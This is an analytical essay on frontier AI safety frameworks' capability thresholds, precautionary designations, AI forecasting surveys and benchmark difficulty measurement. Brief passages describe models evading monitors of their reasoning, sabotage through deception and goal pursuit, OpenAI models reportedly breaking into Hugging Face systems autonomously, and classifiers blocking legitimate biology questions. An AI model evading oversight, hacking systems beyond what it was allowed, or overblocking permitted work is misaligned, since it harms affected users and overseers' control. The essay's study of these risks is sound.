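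Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give early warning. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. Moving it is reasonable if the test has proved too easy, but this also lets a company with a product to release decide whether its own alarm was premature.

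Even a perfect test of novices would leave OpenAI's High level unclear. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the definition could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Roughly 131,500 people earned American biology degrees in 2022, and enabling 0.01% of them, about 13 people, could be very serious. But a trial with 77 AI users, like Active Site's, would have less than a 1% chance of recording even one such success. If the definition includes 0.01% of novices, it therefore covers risks that no trial of a practical size could reliably detect.

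### A researcher at which stage of their career?

Comparing a model with a researcher is also difficult because AI doesn't acquire skills in the order people do. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could do all their own engineering but overran a page limit, a mistake that would embarrass a new employee. It is hard to say whether such agents are above or below entry level.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its entry-level research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The company published a report on sabotage risk anyway, to avoid relying only on an uncertain judgement.

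Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. In the July version, a model reaches the AI research level if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The level can also be reached through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. Anthropic would look for a year in which AI advances as much as it normally would in two. If the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally tripled in a year, the combined gain would be 9 times, and doubling the rate of progress would raise it to 81 times (9 × 9).

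Measuring the speed of progress avoids having to rank a model's uneven skills against a human career, but someone still has to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. Unless the company predicts the acceleration correctly, it will also find out only after progress has sped up. For its Critical level of self-improvement, OpenAI calls a "superhuman research-scientist agent" a leading indicator and a sustained fivefold speed-up in producing new generations of models a lagging one. If OpenAI is right, the comparison with people is less precise but gives more warning.

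### Dangers that no human profile fits

A model can be dangerous because of its speed, price or number of copies, even if a person with the same skill would be harmless. OpenAI recognised this in 2023, when it compared a model of ordinary persuasive ability to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". Its current High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of software flaws, whether or not they match a person's ability.

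Human comparisons fit less well when the danger comes from the AI itself. OpenAI's governance framework has tiers for the risk that people lose control of a model. A Tier 2 model does work "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. But a model that often fails at long projects might still be very good at hiding what it does, and the definition doesn't make clear which tier it would belong in. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

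A disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why such combinations matter. In February 2026 it became OpenAI's first model to reach High in cybersecurity, and safety experts claimed that the company had failed to add the required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, and said this model had not demonstrated it (Fortune, 2026). In July, different OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reportedly operated on their own for days. According to Fortune, this would seem to meet the standard for autonomy. The framework has no High or Critical level for autonomy that could have settled the matter beforehand.

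Anthropic's level for sabotage, by contrast, depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, so the developer doesn't need to decide which human the model resembles. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. A fairly ordinary model with wide access could therefore reach the level before a more capable one without access to anything important.

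### In defence of human yardsticks

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to mention human credentials in a safety policy. A company director or legislator can picture someone who has taken one biology course, but would need a long explanation to understand what a 44% score on a virology test means. The risk from a weapon also depends on the qualifications needed to make it. If only a few hundred specialists can make a weapon, enabling everyone with a science degree to make it would enormously increase the number of possible attackers. Testing the model alone cannot show how large that increase would be.

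Early alarms may also be the safer mistake. Let p be the probability that a model has reached a dangerous level, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of applying them. A developer comparing expected costs should apply the safeguards if:

p × H > C

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of safeguards, the developer should add them once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. On this reasoning, waiting for proof would be a serious mistake, and a test that models pass before they are dangerous could still be useful. The argument is weaker if safeguards are expensive, or if repeated false alarms make people stop responding.

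A precautionary designation applies this reasoning. The developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it can't rule that out, even though nobody has shown that the model has. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this for biology in 2025, and OpenAI did it for cybersecurity in 2026.

### The biology alarms of 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections required by ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, though it had not determined that the model had done so. The protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and stronger security against theft of the model.

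OpenAI gave its own warning a month later in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. It expected upcoming models to reach High, but noted that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. On 17 July, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

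The Active Site trial is a rough check on Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, because its participants used that model among others. Many of them were biology students, who are close to the people Anthropic's definition describes. The trial found no clear gain, which suggests that the alarm was early, but the result was too imprecise to show that the alarm was false. The trial also didn't test whether AI could help with planning or obtaining materials, which matter for the threshold too.

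Even if the decision was early, it gave Anthropic time to improve its safeguards before stronger models arrived. The precaution began with one model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 policy, notes that Anthropic has since committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons levels, whatever its competitors do.

An early alarm in biology probably did only modest harm, since the safeguards let most people keep using the models. Biologists whose legitimate questions the classifiers block would disagree. The simple calculation is likely to leave out the harm to them if a company counts only its own expenses.

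### The cyber alarm of 2026

OpenAI followed the same approach with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and stressed that the assessment was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

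OpenAI was thus able to replace a precaution with a judgement in 25 days, while the biology alarms of 2025 are still unresolved, partly because the cyber threshold is defined by a task. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them in many well-protected systems without human help. Researchers can give the model such systems and see whether its exploits work. To test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, they have to recruit novices and wait for months. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold's wording, because almost any test is faster on a computer than in a laboratory. OpenAI also made the final decision about its own model.

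The cyber alarm was also more disruptive. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra, so the Astra alarm was not the only reason for the delays. Still, if precautionary designations regularly cause such delays, developers will have a strong incentive to conclude that they can rule out a model having reached a threshold.

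Companies also have an incentive to change the threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework when, according to the Free Press Journal, its models were approaching or crossing levels that largely dated from 2023. A company can have innocent reasons to do this, since people who wrote definitions before the models existed were bound to get some wrong. But outsiders will find it hard to tell a better definition from a more convenient one unless the company also reports how its current models would have been rated under the old wording.

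Another activated threshold may concern AI research. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. The campaign group Future of Life Institute was criticising the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Techkoll's article is a short, AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence about which level was involved.

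## A 2025 survey that forecast several risk areas at once

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project asked people to predict which of OpenAI's risk levels would rise by the end of 2025. Respondents also predicted how well AI would do by then at mathematics, hacking, programming, machine-learning research and everyday computer work. Largely the same people answered every question, so differences between respondents can't explain why some forecasts were better. If a task's prestige misled them, we would expect them to have underestimated AI at mathematics and overestimated it at everyday computer work.

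### Who answered

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, promoting the survey on Twitter and through their mailing list. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

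The respondents followed AI much more closely than the biologists in the earlier surveys, so they had less need to guess AI's abilities from how hard tasks are for humans. A prestige effect among them would therefore be strong evidence for the thesis. If they show none, forecasters who know less about AI might still show one.

Each forecast below is the median of the respondents' median estimates. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, decided how the questions resolved. He also entered forecasts, but kept his name off the leaderboard because of that role, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He had little discretion in resolving the benchmark questions, but a good deal in resolving one of the risk levels.

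### Five benchmarks

FrontierMath was the most elite of the five tests. It has hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called them exceptionally challenging. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, which took the fastest human teams from two minutes to nearly 25 hours, depending on the task. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects.

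OSWorld tests routine computer work, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of its tasks, typically in about two minutes each.

The last column of the table shows the expected improvement divided by the actual improvement, so a figure below 1 means that respondents expected too little.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
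|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |

A skill's prestige is a poor predictor of these errors. Respondents were almost exactly right about AI's performance in elite mathematics, but they underestimated AI at the most ordinary of the five skills. Only Cybench, which tests expert hacking, fits the thesis well, because AI did much better on it than respondents expected.

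The OSWorld error is less informative than it looks. Respondents who forecast low scores tended to think that the tasks depended on understanding images, which language models did badly. That is a belief about what is hard for machines, and anyone who accepted Moravec's paradox might have shared it. Epoch AI points out that AI can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. A major update in July also altered most of the tasks, so the starting and final scores don't measure quite the same thing.

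The RE-Bench forecast may also have been less accurate than the table suggests. The result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that companies train their models to do well on this test, and others that scores rise quickly once they start climbing. But all the models Epoch AI had run solved 87% of the problems between them, so a score of 88% would have required a single model to solve slightly more than all of those models together. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the AI 2027 scenario was also too high, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. A year after the AI Digest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast too low a score on a harder programming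 test, so forecasters don't consistently misjudge AI's programming ability in one direction.

### The mathematics forecast before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate largely by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on the test, where no earlier model had scored above 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it. The AI Futures Project's leaderboard lists 138 forecasters from before the announcement and 275 from after. Combining the two groups happened to give almost exactly the right answer.

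The earlier forecasts fit the prestige thesis much better than the combined one. People who expected AI to outdo human workers within a few years still expected its mathematics to improve only slowly, and o3 beat their median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. But FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 arrived, so these forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. They may have lacked evidence, whether or not they also had an exaggerated respect for mathematicians. After o3's result, respondents went from expecting too little progress to expecting slightly too much.

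Part of the later overestimate may come from how OpenAI measured o3. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI, whose tests supplied the final result, never measured o3 above about 18.7%.

One forecast about a prestigious subject, mathematics, was too high because it explicitly judged difficulty by human qualifications. Epoch AI's analysis reports that in May 2025 its writer expected AI to score clearly above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems should have scored close to 75%. The writer now thinks that these levels don't cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

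### Other reasons for the Cybench error

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found that many did not extrapolate from earlier scores and said only that they expected the test to be hard. They may have been judging by how hard the tasks are for humans, since the tasks come from competitions for professionals, but their explanations were too vague to show this. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting what companies would publish, so their low forecasts don't show that they thought AI would be bad at hacking.

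Binksmith and colleagues also gave respondents an out-of-date best score of 35% as a starting point, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error.

The survey's most striking error was in a revenue forecast, which didn't require respondents to judge how hard any task is for AI. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. An old starting figure also contributed to this error. Respondents started from $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same 3.4-fold growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which is still far too low.

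Respondents may also have had one overall speed of AI progress in mind instead of judging each skill separately. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to give high forecasts on others. Members of the AI Futures Project did particularly well on Cybench, where AI advanced faster than most people expected. But two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench because they had overestimated AI progress on it.

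### The risk levels

The other questions were about the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, as rated before safeguards were applied. The weapons category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | yes |
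| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | unresolved |
| Weapons | Medium to High | 30% | yes |

Accounts of the starting levels differ. Binksmith and colleagues write that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was Low for weapons and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI gives the reverse. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) supports Epoch AI on cybersecurity, since it describes the deep research model as the first to reach Medium in that area. For weapons, the survey question was about reaching High, which fits a starting level of Medium. Binksmith and colleagues probably swapped the two.

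The cybersecurity and autonomy levels had both risen by 25 February 2025, five weeks after the survey closed. But the autonomy rating is weak evidence about whether an AI could run itself reliably for weeks, because OpenAI raised it for o3-mini's improvements in coding and research engineering. Respondents had also forecast those skills through the benchmarks.

A common way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

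(p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The median forecasts scored 0.16 on cybersecurity and 0.12 on autonomy, an average of 0.14. If the weapons question resolves "yes", it scores 0.49 and raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. If it resolves "no", the average falls to 0.12. So whether the group forecast risk levels well depends on how the weapons question resolves, and the sources conflict on that.

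### Did OpenAI reach High for weapons?

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said the weapons question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked biological and chemical risks differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". The forecasting website Metaculus carried copies of the survey's questions. Its cybersecurity question, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, shows a "yes", but its weapons question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, was still unresolved in July 2026, with a probability of 10%.

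A "yes" is defensible because OpenAI treated models as High during 2025. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5* report both describe the designation as precautionary, so a respondent could have judged AI's abilities correctly and still lost points for not predicting OpenAI's caution.

Epoch AI goes further and concludes that respondents were wrong to doubt that AI could help non-experts, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard. Epoch AI also cites a study as showing that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. The study appears to be the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the clear error there concerned a test score, not uplift.

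Forecasters who doubted that AI would help novices underestimated it if OpenAI's declared level is the measure. But Active Site's trial, which measured uplift directly, suggests that forecasters should have been more doubtful. The trial used models older than GPT-5.2, so Epoch AI could be right about GPT-5.2, but neither a level OpenAI declared as a precaution nor a virology score is enough to establish that.

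Even if the weapons forecast was too low, OpenAI's release rules could explain, without any appeal to prestige, why it was lower than the forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, but it could release one rated High only if safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. This gave it a reason to avoid declaring High that did not apply to Medium. Epoch AI doubts that this incentive was the main cause of the error because it would affect every category, but two of the questions concerned only a rise to Medium.

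Persuasion is the fairer comparison because its forecast also required a High rating. Respondents thought a High rating slightly more likely for persuasion than for weapons, but OpenAI dropped the category before the forecast could be checked. Its last persuasion ratings depended on more than skill. In February, OpenAI rated deep research as Medium, noting that the system wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for mass campaigns.

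### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, finished third in the survey and reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where she underestimated it. She thinks her risk-level forecasts were fine, but she predicted revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the true figure.

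Her benchmark errors look like what prestige would produce, because in forecasts she made on a single day, she underestimated AI only at elite mathematics. But most of the objections to the pre-o3 forecasts also apply to hers, since she too had no trend to work from. She also overestimated AI at expert hacking and research engineering, so prestige could explain her errors only if it distorted her forecast for mathematics alone.

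In January 2026 she made predictions for that year, which are a second test. For mathematics, she gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top journal. For logistics, she gave it an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party and a 20% chance of organising a wedding with 100 guests.

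Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Olympiad. AI had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, though people told Cotra that it still couldn't explain the results well enough to write the papers. She found no clear case of AI organising a birthday party unaided, and organising the wedding was still far off. She judged mathematics to be "clearly well ahead" of her predictions and logistics roughly on track.

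This is better support for the prestige thesis than anything in the 2025 survey, though it comes from one forecaster who scored herself with help from two AI models. Some of her other results fit the thesis less well. She also underestimated AI at video games, where her first test was to match a typical ten-year-old. By early March, she had already concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast for software engineering was much too low. Mathematics also differs from party planning in more than prestige, because software can check a formal proof, while a mistake in choosing a wedding venue may not show until the wedding.

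## Measuring task difficulty from machine results

To forecast when AI would organise a wedding or write a publishable mathematics paper, Cotra had to judge how hard each task would be for a machine. For some tasks, researchers can measure this difficulty instead, by giving the same tasks to many models and recording which models complete each one. If only the strongest models complete a task, it is hard for AI, even if people find it easy.

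Item response theory is a statistical method, first developed for human exams, that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from a table of results. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If a is large, a small gain in ability turns rare success into routine success. If a is zero, every model has the same chance, so results on the task can't be used to measure ability.

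Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 and complete a task 12%, 27% and 50% of the time. These results fit the curve if a and b are both 1. Now suppose the best models gain one unit of ability a year. They will reach 80% success about 1.4 years after they reach 50%, because the curve passes 80% where ability exceeds difficulty by ln 4, or 1.39 units. If a were 2, they would need only 0.7 years.

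A forecaster could use the curve two years before the 50% point, when the best model succeeds 12% of the time, but that one result wouldn't be enough. A 12% success rate means that a(θ − b) is about −2, so the task could be two units above the model's ability if a is 1, or one unit above it if a is 2. The forecaster would need results from models of different abilities to distinguish these cases.

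In practice nobody knows the abilities beforehand either, so a computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit the whole table. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit.

The table can also have gaps. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had results for only 51% of the pairs of models and tasks in *BRIDGE*. When they deleted half of those results and repeated the analysis, the new difficulty ranking correlated at 0.97 with the old one.

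### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common. But models released between them may have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, and those overlaps let Epoch AI put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

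Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They use the same curve but treat each benchmark as a single task, and they replace the model's chance of success with its average score because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

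The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

On the paper's original scale, the best models' ability rose about 0.55 units a year. If a new benchmark's difficulty is 0.55 units above the best model's ability, the trend implies that AI will score 50% on it about a year later. Ho and colleagues tested this kind of forecast from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. This error is much smaller than the virology panel's, though an average over dozens of tests is easier to predict than a single skill.

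The forecast also depends on the rate of progress staying the same. Ho and colleagues estimate that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. A benchmark one unit away would take nearly three years at the first rate and about a year and a half at the second. Their method for detecting such changes isn't reliable enough to use alone, because it found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

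### Comparing human and machine difficulty

Once researchers have measured how difficult tasks are for machines, they can check how well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, compared human times with models' results on 170 software tasks. The logarithm of human time explained 80% to 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded. Liu and colleagues replaced success rates with difficulty estimates from item response theory, and human time explained 81% of the variation in those estimates on the same tasks. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in the 2025 survey, the figure was only 45%.

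*RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings of contest mathematics problems with models' accuracy and found a weaker relationship. The table also includes the exam results that Li and colleagues reported. The comparison is rough because the first two correlations are square roots of the published shares of variation, while the others are rank correlations.

| Tasks | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation with difficulty for AI |
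|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | time taken | 0.9 |
| Cybench | time of first human solution | 0.67 |
| Contest mathematics | ratings | 0.52 |
| SAT mathematics | students' results | 0.39 |
| Medical licensing exam | students' results | 0.13 |

Some of the difference comes from how widely the tasks vary. METR's tasks take people from one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings. Human time can easily separate tasks at the two ends of such a range, even if it poorly predicts which of two one-hour tasks a model will fail. An exam written for one group of students covers a much narrower range. Similarly, height predicts strength well in a group of toddlers and adults, but less well among adults alone.

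So within software, forecasters can rely on human difficulty for broad comparisons but not fine ones. None of these correlations shows whether human difficulty can predict the order in which AI will learn virology, laboratory work and persuasion, because each was measured on tasks of one general kind.

### Exceptions in computer work

Several 2026 benchmarks of routine computer work show where difficulty for people and difficulty for machines diverge. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorted its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Of the tasks that would take over two hours, 76.3% were also hard for AI agents, meaning that five models averaged less than 0.3 out of 1. The share fell to 57.4% for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 44.4% for shorter ones. Longer tasks were more often hard for agents, as a forecaster would expect, but agents still did badly on nearly half of the tasks that people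 find easy.

Such exceptions were very rare in Li and colleagues' exam questions, probably because computer work requires more than knowledge. *OS-Omni* (2026) reports that agents often make a visible change to a document and then fail to save it, or forget a value they have copied. People cope well with pop-up windows and small changes to a program's layout, but they may be slower than agents at repetitive data entry.

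Even specialists who write tests for AI misjudge which tasks it will find hard. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) labelled network-administration questions easy or hard in advance. Capable models solved one hard question, about transferring a server's address records, at least 98% of the time. Some weaker models did poorly on two easy questions that involved comparisons. Llama 3.1 solved one 10% of the time and the other 33% of the time. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) accepts difficulty for a human expert as a reasonable starting point, but recommends testing tasks on models as the best available check.

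### Time horizons still depend on people

METR's time horizons use almost the same curve as item response theory, but with difficulty fixed in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take. Only the model's ability and the steepness of its curve come from its results. Kwa and colleagues chose this approach partly because it gives an answer in hours and partly because one model's horizon then doesn't depend on how other models did. The disadvantage is that the formula cannot represent a two-hour task that is unusually easy for AI, so a model's success on it looks like noise.

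The result also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and models failed at it every time in about 30 runs. Across this small set of problems, the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did.

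For long tasks, the human times may be too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and on many of the longest tasks people failed more than half the time. Applying METR's method to people gives them a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

Liu and colleagues try to reduce the need to time people. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty for AI corresponded to people taking 2.26 times as long. They used this relationship to estimate how long people would take on other benchmarks, and found that the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every six months. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, though they present it as independent, because the conversion relies on METR's human times.

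### Rating what a task demands

Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has attempted. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating what each task requires. They wrote 18 scales, including ones for logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above.

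A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on every other scale are no higher than that level. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues give an example of using abilities to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

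For each of 15 models, they trained a simple program to estimate from the ratings how likely the model was to answer a question correctly. They then measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. The average, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the questions' text did equally well on familiar material but worse on new tasks and benchmarks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

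Human ideas of difficulty still influence this method, because the scales draw on human psychology and Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people. But a rater only has to judge how much logical reasoning a question needs, which is a much narrower task than predicting when AI will be able to answer it. The models' results then determine how much the rating matters.

Asking an AI for an overall opinion of difficulty seems less reliable. Li and colleagues found that models' estimates of how hard questions are for students matched each other more closely than they matched the students' actual results. Larger models' estimates were not consistently more accurate.

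The scales also give more stable measurements than item response theory, in which adding new models to the table can change the estimates for old ones. In Zhou and colleagues' method, a model's ability estimates depend only on its own results. The same team's *ADELE technical blog* therefore argues that researchers should define a moderate number of basic abilities in advance instead of extracting them from available results.

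The method is still far from able to forecast the dangers in the earlier cases. It covers only written questions, and the collection had too few that the best models couldn't answer. The method can suggest which ability a model lacks for a new task, but someone still has to predict when models will gain that ability.

### Tasks that no model can do

Early warning matters most for dangerous tasks that no model can yet do, but item response theory gives only a lower bound on the difficulty of these tasks. Suppose the best model fails a task in all ten attempts. Its true success rate could be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If the task's discrimination parameter, a, is 1, the task is then at least 1.05 units beyond the model's ability. If ability grows by one unit a year, AI might reach 50% success in about a year, in 20 years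 or never.

After 100 failures in a row, the lower bound rises to 3.5 units. But that calculation also assumes that a is 1, and nobody can estimate a for a task on which every model has failed. If a is 4, AI could fail 100 times in a row and still be less than a year from succeeding at the task half the time.

Software that fits the curve may still produce a difficulty estimate for such a task, but the estimate will depend heavily on the assumptions behind it. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench puzzles that no model had solved, because the estimates would have been unreliable. Ho and colleagues kept very hard benchmarks in their analysis, but think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models have done well. A forecaster who trusted those estimates would predict dates that are too late, as the virology panel did for a different reason.

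A record of failures can give little warning that newer models will succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed to break into AISI's simulated company network, which showed that the network was hard for that model, but not that OpenAI's two newer models would break in on every completed run.

Researchers can get earlier warning by recording rare successes. Liu and colleagues counted a model as succeeding at one of METR's tasks only if it succeeded in at least half its runs. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in two of eight runs gets the same score as one that never succeeds, although the first is much closer to being able to do the task.

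*A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, points out that a test detects changes in ability best near its own level of difficulty. Including a wider range of difficulty lets the test detect changes at more levels of ability, but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. To notice an approaching capability, developers need many questions slightly harder than current models can answer, and they need to keep adding harder ones to replace them as models improve.

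### Errors in the results

Leaked test questions make tasks look easier than they are. Suppose a model could solve half of a test's questions without having seen them, but memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions during training. It will score 60%. If a is 1, its estimated ability will be 0.4 units too high, or about five months of progress in the invented example. METR keeps most of its tasks private to reduce this risk. Zhou and colleagues' scale for how unusual a question is helps to account for leaks, since models are more likely to have seen common questions.

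Poor elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. If better tools raise a model's success rate from 27% to 50%, the task looks one unit easier, or a year closer, though the model is the same. Kwa and colleagues found that elicitation can make a very large difference. They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on elicitation for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models with at most minor changes to the same software. Some of the measured gap between models may therefore reflect how much work the testers did on each one.

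Small details of a test can also change how hard it appears. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* reports that telling agents how many minutes they had left made them act irrationally near the end. *OS-Omni* advises researchers to exclude runs in which the test computer crashed, because counting them as the agent's failures would make the task look harder.

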